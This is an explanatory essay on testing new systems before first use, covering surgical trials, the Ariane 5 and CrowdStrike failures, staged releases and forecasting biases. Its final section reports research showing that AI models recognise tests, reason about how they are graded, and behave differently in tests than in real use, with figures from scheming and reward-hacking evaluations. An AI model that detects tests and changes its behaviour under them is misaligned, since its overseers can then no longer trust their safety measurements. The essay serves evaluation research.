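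Researchers can require surgeons to gain experience before they join a trial. Ramirez and colleagues asked each surgeon for the results of at least ten keyhole operations and two unedited videos. Researchers can also randomly assign patients to surgeons who specialise in one method or the other. Both approaches make the comparison fairer to a new operation, but they measure how it performs when selected surgeons do it. If ordinary surgeons will perform it too, its reliability also depends on their results. In the American study, which did not select surgeons for skill, 9.1% of women who had keyhole surgery for cervical cancer died within four years, against 5.3% of those who had open surgery. The patients were not randomly assigned, and exceptional surgeons may do better, but the study and the trial together are good evidence against keyhole surgery for this cancer as surgeons generally performed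 it.

If a randomised trial waits until every surgeon is proficient, many of them will already be convinced that the new operation is better and will not let chance decide which one their patients receive. The health economist Martin Buxton observed that it always seems too early to evaluate a new technology until suddenly it is too late. The IDEAL framework recommends recording results from the first patient onwards and planning the randomised trial while surgeons are still learning. Early patients still bear more of the risk than later ones, and they can consent to it properly only if the surgeon tells them how many times he or she has done the operation before.

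## Systems that passed their tests and failed in use

Engineers can usually test a machine more thoroughly before its first run than doctors can test a drug, because a part that breaks on a test bench harms nobody. Faults still get through these tests. Ariane 5 reused software from Ariane 4 that had passed its tests, and in June 1996 that software caused the loss of the rocket 39 seconds after the main engine started. In July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers with a file that had passed its checks.

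### Ariane 5's first flight

Ariane 5 had two inertial reference units, which measured the rocket's movements with gyroscopes and accelerometers. One sent data to the main computer and the other ran as a backup. The units had identical hardware and software, and their design was almost the same as on Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to a routine that aligned the units before launch and served no purpose after liftoff.

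The routine still ran for about 40 seconds of flight because, more than ten years earlier, designers had wanted a quick way to restart an Ariane countdown that stopped in its last few seconds. A normal realignment took 45 minutes or more. Launch crews had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch in a different order and did not need it. The board presumed that engineers had kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

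The routine calculated a number that grew with the rocket's horizontal speed. The program converted this number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number stayed well below that limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number became too large to convert.

The backup unit had the error first and shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The active unit was running the same program and measuring the same motion, so it shut down about a twentieth of a second later. It then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which processed them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees from its direction of flight, the air tore the boosters from the core, and the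 self-destruct system fired.

The shutdown rule made sense for the random hardware failures its designers expected, because a healthy backup could take over. But here both units had the same design error. The board thought the units should have kept sending their best estimates.

### The test that engineers left out

Engineers had nearly found the fault by analysis. They had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error but protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against a flight path. The project's partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier never had to show that the unit could handle the new rocket's motion.

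Engineers could have tested the unit by feeding it artificial accelerometer signals for the Ariane 5 trajectory while a turntable rotated its gyroscopes. The signals would have had to be artificial because a test bench cannot reproduce the accelerations of a launch. The board concluded that this test would have exposed the fault.

There was another opportunity at the facility where engineers simulated complete flights. Much of the real equipment took part in those simulations, but software models stood in for the inertial units. The original plan had been to include the real units and feed them artificial signals. In 1992 the project dropped that plan for four reasons:

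- Engineers would already have qualified the units on their own.
- The artificial signals were not precise enough to test the accuracy of the navigation.
- A model could imitate a broken unit, but a real one could not.
- The units worked in steps of one millisecond and the simulator in steps of six, which complicated the connection.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but held that a full simulation also has to show whether the system works as a whole, and that this would have been worth some loss of precision in the signals. Even a rough simulation of Ariane 5's horizontal speed would have triggered this fault by pushing the number past its limit. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software on a computer with the real flight path and reproduced the failure.

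In the engineers' defence, the board noted that reviews in a programme of this size successfully deal with thousands of potential failures, and that software design errors of this type are hard to spot.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches for attacks on its customers' computers. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine.

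CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also updated the sensor with small configuration files that tell it what suspicious behaviour to look for, but it had not treated these files as code and did not release them in stages. In the hearing printed as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the CrowdStrike executive Adam Meyers testified that the company released 10 to 12 of these updates a day and sent each to all customers "in one session".

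In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a template for detecting misuse of the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the template's definition listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. The mistake did no harm as long as each configuration file had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the 21st field, because the program then never looked up the missing input. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard there, as did the first four files that CrowdStrike released with the template, in March and April.

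On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more files, one of which required a particular value for the 21st input. A checking program called the Content Validator had passed that file because it compared files with the definition, which had 21 inputs. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, reached an invalid memory address and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes after releasing it. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many of the affected devices belonged to large organisations. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and some emergency telephone lines went down. One insurer put the losses at $5.4 billion.

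CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three grounds for releasing the files: the stress test in March, trust in the validator, and the success of the four earlier files. None of these was evidence about the 21st field. Every run of the earlier files, possibly on millions of machines, repeated the same easy case. CrowdStrike was describing its own failure, so its judgements deserve some caution. However, it published the crash data behind its technical explanation, and Microsoft had already released its own analysis.

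CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs, made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it, and repaired the validator. It also began to test every field with a specific value and to test each new file inside the program that would read it. These changes protect against one family of mistakes. The company now also releases each file in stages, to successively larger groups of machines with a wait between them, and customers can choose to receive files early, later or not at all. Staged release protects against many more mistakes because it limits the harm from any fault that appears quickly, including faults nobody has thought of.

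According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), the sensor can also detect repeated crashes and put the machine into a safe mode. The company has not described how this performed against a real faulty file.

None of these remedies was new. Representative Eric Swalwell told the hearing that another security firm, Symantec, had crashed its customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec responded by releasing updates gradually, adding an automatic way to restore a working state and moving code out of the kernel.

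### Proven parts and faulty checks

A component's record of success applies only to the conditions in which it was used. By the usual measures, Ariane 5's inertial units were among its safest parts, and Cross and Vesely's method would have counted their earlier flights as evidence of reliability. Counting those flights is reasonable only after someone has listed what differs in the new setting and tested the part against those differences. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that engineers find every unstated assumption in the flight software and check it against the equipment's limits. It also thought that every critical device should come with a statement of the conditions in which it cannot be used.

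At CrowdStrike the check was faulty, and repeating a faulty check adds little. If one file in 50 has a serious fault and a validator catches 95% of the faulty files, about one in 1,000 of the files that pass will be faulty. If there is also a one in ten chance that the validator misses every fault of this kind, the figure rises to about one in 340, and rerunning the same validator can never bring it below about one in 490.

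To find out what kinds of faults a check misses, testers can plant faults and see whether it catches them. CrowdStrike would have found its mismatch in minutes by running the real sensor on a test file with a specific value in each field. People can plant only the faults they think of, so it also helps to have a second check that works differently, such as loading the file on a spare computer and seeing whether the computer still runs.

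### How to design the stages

Three months after the outage, CISA (2024), the American government's cybersecurity agency, worked with the FBI and an Australian counterpart to publish guidance on releasing software safely. Under the guidance, companies should put all code and configuration changes, including files like CrowdStrike's, through well-defined phases. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists the phases as planning, development and testing, internal rollout, and release to a small first group. The table below divides the work into smaller steps so that it also fits procedures other than software.

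| Stage | Faults it can reveal | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| List the ways the procedure could fail | Foreseeable faults and outdated assumptions | Faults nobody imagines, or that people wrongly dismiss |
| Test the parts | Defective parts and parts too weak for known stresses | Faults in how the parts work together |
| Test the assembled whole | Mismatched connections and faults that disable several parts | Faults that only real conditions bring out |
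| Rehearse without consequences | Errors in timing, sequence and staff responses | Anything the rehearsal leaves out or gets wrong |
| Run beside the existing system without acting | Wrong answers to real inputs, including odd ones | Effects of the new system's own actions |
| Release to a small group | Common faults in real use | Rare or slow faults, and faults in kinds of machine the group lacks |
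| Widen in steps | Rarer faults and overloaded shared equipment | Faults that take longer to appear than the wait between steps |

A written list of possible failures works best if it gives the reason for dismissing any entry and the conditions under which that reason holds. Ariane's engineers had listed the variable that later caused the failure. If the entry had said that the margin of safety was valid only for Ariane 4's trajectory, a later reviewer would have had a reason to question the decision to dismiss it.

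A rehearsal has to imitate the real run most closely in whatever is new about it. For Ariane 5 that meant simulating the new trajectory, and for CrowdStrike it meant loading a file that used the 21st field into the actual sensor.

Engineers can run a new system beside an existing one, giving both the same real inputs but letting only the old one act, and then compare the results. This exposes the new system to odd cases that no test writer would have invented. But the comparison can miss errors that accumulate. If new steering software would constantly steer slightly too far left, the recorded error stays small while the old software drives, because the old software keeps the car in its lane. With the new software in control, those errors would add up and the car would leave the road. The new system also needs its own isolated computer, because a faulty file in the kernel can crash a machine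 even if nobody acts on the system's output. A procedure that does something for the first time, such as a first landing on another planet, has no existing system to run beside.

### How large the first group should be

Software engineers call a release to a small group a *canary release*, after the canaries miners used to detect gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* lists three requirements: a way to send the change to only part of the population, a way to judge whether the change is good or bad, and a release process that uses that judgement.

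If a fault affects a share f of all machines, and engineers choose n machines at random, the chance that at least one of them has the fault is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If a fault affects one machine in 1,000, a trial on 1,000 machines has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of including at least one affected machine. A trial on 3,000 has about a 95% chance. This matches the rule of three, by which 3,000 machines without a fault give a 95% upper confidence limit of about 1 in 1,000 on the fault rate.

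| Machines affected | Trial on 100 | Trial on 1,000 | Trial on 3,000 | Trial on 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

A fault that affects every machine shows up immediately, even in a trial on one. The fault in CrowdStrike's file affected nearly every Windows machine with a recent sensor, so releasing the file to a hundred of them first would have revealed the fault about as surely as the failure of 8.5 million did.

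The formula assumes that someone recognises the fault when it happens, which is hard because healthy machines also crash. Suppose 1% of machines crash on an ordinary day for unrelated reasons. In a trial on 1,000 machines, engineers would expect about 10 crashes, give or take 3, and a fault that crashes one more machine in 1,000 would raise the expected number to 11. They would need a trial on about 110,000 machines to have a 95% chance of noticing that increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. This is why Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* says the first group is for finding obvious harm, such as a fivefold rise in the crash rate, and leaves subtle effects to later stages.

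The group also has to resemble the whole population. A company's own staff make a convenient first group, but they may all have new laptops. If a fault affects only an old model that makes up one in 1,000 machines in use, a random sample needs 3,000 machines for a 95% chance of including one. A tester who knows the model exists can add one to the group.

Some faults take time to appear. A program that counts hundredths of a second in a signed 32-bit integer overflows after 248 days, and a one-day trial on a million freshly started machines would not reveal it. Testing 100 machines for 30 days is as informative as testing 3,000 machines for one day if a fault strikes at random at a constant rate, but much more informative if the fault builds up slowly. The drug BIA 10-2474 harmed volunteers only after several daily doses.

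Other faults appear only at scale. Suppose every machine contacts a central server once a minute, and the server can answer 10,000 requests a second, enough for 600,000 machines. A trial on 10,000 machines uses less than 2% of that capacity and succeeds, but a release to a million overloads the server. Engineers who suspect such a fault can find it beforehand by sending the server artificial requests. Otherwise they find it while widening the release, which is a reason to keep widening in steps even after the first group has done well.

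New Relic, which sells monitoring software, describes the resulting trade-off, drawing on a talk by a Google engineer. A larger group represents the population better but puts more machines at risk, and a longer trial gives better data but delays the release. Delaying a security update leaves customers without its protection against new attacks. But CrowdStrike's file crashed machines so quickly that an hour's pause after the first group would probably have been enough to reveal the fault.

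There is little public evidence on how many failures small-group release prevents. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports that Waze, which makes a navigation app, estimates the technique can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. One of them worked for Waze and the other for Google Cloud, which promotes the technique, so the estimate is unlikely to be too low. Even by this estimate, other precautions are needed for the remaining three quarters of incidents.

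### Going ahead with gaps in the testing

Sometimes a run has to go ahead before every stage is complete, because waiting does harm or no test can reproduce the missing conditions. The most useful precaution is then to limit exposure. Suppose a company releases an update to 1,000 machines, then 10,000 more, then 100,000 more, and moves to the next group only if no machine has failed. A fault that affects one machine in 1,000 will hit about five machines on average before the company stops. If the company releases the same update to 8.5 million machines at once, the fault will hit about 8,500.

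There should also be a recovery method that works after the system has failed. CrowdStrike replaced its faulty file within 78 minutes, but many machines that had received the file could no longer start properly and so could not simply download the new one. Technicians at first had to repair them by hand. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take more than two million hours of work. An automatic method followed on 22 July, and about 99% of the sensors were running again by 29 July. A company can test its recovery method by deliberately breaking a few spare machines and trying to restore them.

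Rescue depends on having people and equipment in place before the procedure is run. At the hearing, Representative Mike Ezell of Mississippi pointed out that rural workers could have waited days for the right technician. The men who received TGN1412 were luckier, because their trial took place on the site of a hospital with an intensive care unit. Dosing them one at a time would have reduced the number who needed intensive care.

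Those in charge should set the stopping rules before the run, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result. Each rule needs a measurement, a threshold and someone who must act when the threshold is crossed. It should also cover missing data, since a crashed computer cannot send any. Too many rules can lead staff to ignore alarms. If engineers watch 20 independent measurements, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one alarm will go off in 64% of good releases. Tightening each threshold to a 0.25% chance of a false alarm reduces that figure to about 5%.

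Finally, someone outside the project should have the power to refuse approval. Ariane's reviews included outside experts, and partners at several levels had jointly agreed which variables to protect, yet nobody recognised the danger. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board asked for external reviewers who would examine the substance of the arguments instead of confirming that checks had been done. A reviewer who can only advise may be overruled to meet a launch date. The power to refuse may make reviewers too cautious, since they will be blamed for an accident but not for the harm caused by a delay, so it is sensible to require written reasons for refusals as well as approvals.

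Some steps, such as a rocket's lift-off or a new operation, can't be done at a smaller scale, but engineers can still reduce what they put at risk. The first Ariane 5 flew without a crew, and its self-destruct system worked, so the debris fell on about 12 square kilometres of mostly swamp and savanna. But the rocket also carried four research satellites, which didn't have to be on a first flight.

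More testing of the other steps does not reduce the risk from a step that nobody can test. If engineers reduce the combined risk of everything else to 1%, but the untested step has a one in ten chance of failing, the run still has about an 11% chance of failing. Even the one in ten estimate has to come from theory or from the record of similar first runs. If that risk of loss is unacceptable, the remaining choices are to redesign the procedure so that the step can be tested, to put less at stake, or not to go ahead.

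## How people misjudge untested plans and lucky successes

Whoever approves a step that nobody can test has to estimate its risk. If the step works, people will use the result to judge both the estimate and the person who made it. In psychology experiments, people tend to expect their own plans to go more smoothly than similar plans have gone before, and to rate a decision more highly once it has turned out well.

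### Judging a decision by its result

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. Success would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from the operation. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when told the operation succeeded and −0.05 when told the man died, although the odds were the same. Across seven such pairs of cases, the average difference was 0.70 points.

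A result can be fair evidence about a decision if the decision-maker knew something that the judge does not. A patient's death, for example, might suggest that the physician ignored a warning. *Outcome bias* is the effect that the result still has on the judgment when the judge already has all the relevant information. To isolate it, Baron and Hershey also used bets on a fair roulette wheel, where the decision-maker could have no extra information. Forty people rated the bets from −30 to 30. A man who gave up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 was rated 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The average gap over four such pairs was 9.9 points.

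The effect was smaller in another of their experiments, in which 29 people rated medical decisions. The instructions stressed that the physician knew no more than the raters did and would not perform the procedure. The gap was 2.9 points on the same 60-point scale.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people. Each person read only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier rating. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had, both large for a psychology experiment. But the replication used only one story. It also had no group that rated the decision without learning the result, so it cannot show whether success raises the rating or failure lowers it.

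The two studies differ on whether people think outcomes should count when judging a decision. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students, and seven said no, yet those seven still showed the bias. In the replication, only 44 people said outcomes should not count, and most of the others said they should. Warning people that outcomes may sway their judgment is unlikely to help if they think outcomes should count.

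### Near misses

*How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. In one experiment, participants rated a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck, and they judged the lucky manager much like the successful one. In another, everyone received the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group felt safer and made riskier choices.

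Feeling safer after a near miss can be reasonable, because surviving a hazard is some evidence that the hazard is small. It becomes a mistake when people ignore what else the near miss revealed. Suppose engineers think there is a 5% chance that a joint has a design flaw. If the joint is sound, its seal erodes on one flight in 100 and never fails. If the joint is flawed, the seal erodes on half of all flights, and one eroded seal in 20 fails. Then a flight lands safely with an eroded seal. The safe landing alone should lower the engineers' estimate of the chance of a flaw from 5% to 4.9%, but taking the erosion into account as well should raise it to 71%.

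How people describe a near miss also affects what they do next. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used stories about hurricanes and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. Reviewers can apply this by asking what would have happened without the luck.

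The near-miss findings deserve less confidence than those on outcome bias, because both near-miss papers come from the same small group of researchers. Independent replication matters in this field. When Zwaan, Nosek, Errington and their colleagues tried to replicate 164 papers from the social and behavioural sciences, they succeeded with about half.

### The Challenger estimates

Before the loss of Challenger, NASA officials treated Shuttle flights with eroded booster seals as successes rather than near misses. Feynman reported that engineers put the risk of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. All 24 missions before Challenger's last flight had returned, but this was weak evidence about which estimate was right. The chance of 24 safe returns was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were, so the record favoured the managers'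 figure by a factor of only about 1.3. The loss of the 25th mission favoured the engineers' figure by a factor of 1,000. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 missions, or 1 in 68.

The managers' figure may not be a case of the biases seen in the laboratory. Feynman offered two explanations for it. The managers may have sincerely believed it, in which case they had communicated remarkably badly with their own engineers. Or they may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's perfection to keep the money coming. Better methods of judgement can help with the first problem but do little about the second, because people who benefit from a low figure can reach one by almost any method.

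### The planning fallacy

The *planning fallacy* is the tendency to believe that one's own project will go as planned while knowing that most similar projects have run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 students when they would submit their final-year theses, and when they would submit them if everything went as badly as it possibly could. The 33 who finished during the study had predicted 34 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than a third of all 37 students met their best estimate, and fewer than half met their worst-case estimate.

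In a second study, students were on average 74% sure that they would finish an academic project by the time they predicted, but they finished only 37% of the projects on time. In a third, students thought aloud while predicting. About 71% of their thoughts were about how the work would proceed, 3% about future obstacles and 7% about past projects. When they recalled a project that had run late, they tended to blame temporary causes, which gave them a reason not to expect the same delay again.

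Students who expected to take longer on their theses generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. A manager could therefore use such forecasts to rank projects by expected duration, while adding time to all of them.

People do not always underestimate how long a task will take. In a research review, *From Origami to Software Development*, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2012) found that underestimates outnumbered overestimates in engineering and management studies but not in psychology studies. They also complained that many researchers fail to distinguish the hours a job takes from the date it is finished. A student may correctly estimate that an essay needs ten hours of work but misjudge when those hours will be free. Task length also matters. In *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, Roy and Christenfeld (2008) studied tasks of up to 15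 minutes and found that people overestimated tasks under two minutes and underestimated longer ones. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen suspect that random error produces part of this pattern.

None of these experiments measured whether people underestimate the chance that a plan will fail outright. They plausibly do, since someone who pictures a plan going smoothly leaves out breakdowns as well as delays. But delays are common, while a planner may never have seen a catastrophic failure, so people may misjudge the two by different amounts.

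### Forecasting from similar cases

The obvious remedy is to ask how similar projects turned out before considering the details of one's own. Psychologists call this taking the *outside view*. In the formal version, called *reference class forecasting*, forecasters choose a set of comparable past projects and use the distribution of their outcomes as the starting estimate for the new one.

Buehler and colleagues tested a simple version on 123 students who had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. One group just predicted when they would finish. Another first described how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third did the same, then worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they kept to that pattern, and wrote a plausible story of how that could happen.

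| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Average error, early or late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Recalled and connected them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 days |

Remembering the past had little effect on students' predictions until they had to apply it to the task at hand. Even then, the predictions became less biased but no more accurate. They were too late about as often as too early, and the errors were just as large. Removing the bias helps an organisation that runs many projects, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. It also gives fairer odds for a single first run, but it doesn't show whether that particular project will go well.

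Relying on past experience can also make a forecast too pessimistic. The students recalled usually finishing about one day before a deadline. Had they predicted the same for this tutorial, they would have been far too pessimistic, because they finished about three days before a one-week deadline and five days before a two-week one.

Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, tested reference class forecasting on personal projects in four studies with 1,425 people in total, and it reduced optimistic bias in three of them. In two earlier studies with 322 people, knowing that they tended to finish late did not make people's predictions more cautious, so the benefit seems to depend on working through the past cases. Friesdorf also cites work by Bent Flyvbjerg in which the method reduced bias in forecasts for infrastructure projects, which are much closer to an engineering programme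 than a student's homework is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Planning Fallacy* strongly recommends forecasting from similar past projects, and advises planners to ignore any special reasons their own project should go faster. But it limits this advice to projects that broadly resemble earlier ones. With a new procedure, people usually disagree about that resemblance. For example, the failure rate for early flights of new rockets runs from 10% to 73% depending on which rockets the analyst counts. A sensible response is to try several reference classes, or sets of past cases, and see whether the decision changes. If a 10% chance of failure is already too high to put a crew on board, planners don't need to settle whether the true figure is 10% or 45%. If the decision does change, they know which similarity they have to argue for.

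### Imagining that the plan has failed

Another remedy is the *premortem*, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised. Shortly before a team commits to a plan, its leader asks everyone to imagine that they carried it out and it failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading their reasons aloud, and the team changes the plan or adds tests to deal with the most serious ones.

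The exercise gives people with doubts a respectable reason to voice them. Writing separately also keeps the first speaker from setting the direction for everyone else. If eight people think independently and each has a 20% chance of thinking of a particular fault, there is an 83% chance (1 − 0.8⁸) that at least one of them writes it down. Adding more people barely helps if they all share the assumption that keeps them from seeing the fault.

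There is less evidence for imagined failure than its popularity suggests. In 1989 the psychologists Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave longer explanations for an event when they took it as certain than when it only might happen. This supports telling the team that the plan *has* failed, but a longer list of reasons may not be more accurate. In a related study reported in 2004, students became less overconfident and less prone to the planning fallacy after listing reasons why they might do badly in an exam. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues could not replicate either effect in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (2018). The thesis study is also discouraging, because the students' worst-case dates were off by about 23 days on average, as much as their best estimates.

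These results do not refute the premortem, because they come from students listing worries on their own rather than a team reviewing a design. They do suggest using a premortem to find faults to test for rather than to estimate how likely failure is. A premortem takes less than an hour, and finding one real fault that the tests would have missed could easily justify that time.

### From the laboratory to the review room

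Most participants in these experiments read a short story, received the exact odds and had nothing at stake. Engineers in a design review may spend months on the evidence, argue with colleagues and answer for the result. Their expertise could make them less biased, but they aren't given the true odds, so they have more reason to learn from outcomes and can more easily read too much into them. Aiyer and colleagues cite research suggesting that outcome bias in medicine weakens with seniority. They also cite a study of basketball coaches, who were more likely to change strategy after a loss, even one so narrow that it provided little information. The bias therefore also affects experienced professionals with a great deal at stake, though its size in the laboratory is a poor guide to its size in an engineering review.

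Accident investigators can also make errors. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event had turned out overestimated how likely that result had seemed to others, an error called *hindsight bias*. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the finding, with 890 participants, and two failed attempts.

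A fair test of whether an accident was foreseeable uses only the information people had before it happened. The night before Challenger's launch, the booster manufacturer's engineers warned that cold might stop the seals from working. The discussion focused on flights with damaged seals, which had launched in both warm and cool weather and showed no clear pattern. The presidential commission later included the undamaged flights as well. Seals had suffered heat damage on all four of the coolest flights, at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. A pattern this strong would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The figures were available before the launch and the engineers already suspected temperature, so criticizing the omission of the undamaged flights does not depend on hindsight. A critic who searched the records after an accident for any variable that happened to fit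 would have a much weaker case.

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue in *Timid choices and bold forecasts* that excess caution and excess optimism both come from treating each decision as unique. Planners who ignore past projects forecast too optimistically, and people who consider each gamble alone refuse risks that would be reasonable as part of a series. Suppose a company can invest in ten independent projects, each with an even chance of gaining $2 million or losing $1 million. A manager who considers one project sees a 50% chance of a loss. All ten together gain $5 million on average and have a 17% chance of losing money, which happens only if three or fewer succeed.

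If a manager is both too hopeful about forecasts and too timid about risks, the errors may partly cancel, and correcting only the forecasts could lead the company to reject good projects. Outside reviewers will not necessarily make forecasts more accurate, because they can be too pessimistic. In the last of Buehler and colleagues' studies, observers overestimated how long other people would take to finish. The argument for accepting more risk holds only when gains on some projects can make up for losses on others. A successful flight does not make up for a crew killed on another, and a company bankrupted by one failure cannot carry out its remaining projects.

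## Forecasting an AI model's behaviour before release

A new AI model usually replaces one that people already use, so its developer has a closer precedent than most people planning a procedure for the first time. The developer knows what users asked the old model and how often it misbehaved. But most pre-release tests use tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, which can show that a fault exists but not how often users will encounter it.

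*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests another method, *deployment simulation*, which involves replaying old conversations with a new model and counting its faults. The researchers, from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, compared the method's forecasts with what happened after release.

### Why ordinary tests are poor guides to frequency

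Ordinary tests cover only the faults that their writers thought of. They also rely on prompts chosen for being difficult, and a new model may do better than its predecessor on those prompts but worse in use. One of OpenAI's test sets, Challenging Prompts, consists of real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. On the relevant prompts, the rate of disallowed sexual content fell from 6.6% with GPT-5.1 to 3.9% with its successor, GPT-5.2, but in use it rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

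*Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), from the rival developer Anthropic, describes a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. It argues that a claim that one model is safer than another is only as sound as the test behind it. A test that counts refusals, for example, can reward the wrong behaviour. Business Standard explains that a model that refused every question about suicide would score well on such a test but fail people who needed support.

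Single-message tests miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes Anthropic's warning that a model which handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user, and failing the tested model if any of its replies is inappropriate. If each reply independently had a 2% chance of being inappropriate, about 18% of ten-reply conversations would fail. Simulated conversations are better than single messages at finding faults, but their failure rate is not a forecast of the rate after release, because a simulated user may push harder than real users do. In its guidance for research grants, Anthropic asks applicants to check simulated users against real usage where possible.

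### Evaluation awareness

A heat shield behaves the same way in a test as in flight if the conditions are the same, but an AI model may notice signs that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Recognising a test in this way is called *evaluation awareness*. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Needham and colleagues in which leading models distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance.

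Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model a transcript and asked whether the transcript came from a test or from real use. A monitor searched the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend). Another monitor looked for *metagaming*, reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen.

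| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (scoring well by cheating) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

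The near-perfect detection of ordinary tests is less alarming than it looks, because the model seems to have relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, and recognising an exam would not necessarily change its answers. The 26.8% rate also comes almost entirely from a single test, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts and had a rate of 44%. Eight of the other fourteen scheming tests had a rate of zero.

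But *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. The version on OpenAI's research blog reports that metagaming increased during capabilities training of o3 and later models.

People usually worry that a model will behave better in a test than in use. The evidence is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts two findings. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that reasoning about being in a test had little effect on the behaviour of several models with public parameters, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often.

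*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, found that six models responded worse to warnings in a safety test than in similar real situations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models' success rates were 10 to 37 percentage points lower in the test, even though their reasoning mentioned a test in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of real ones.

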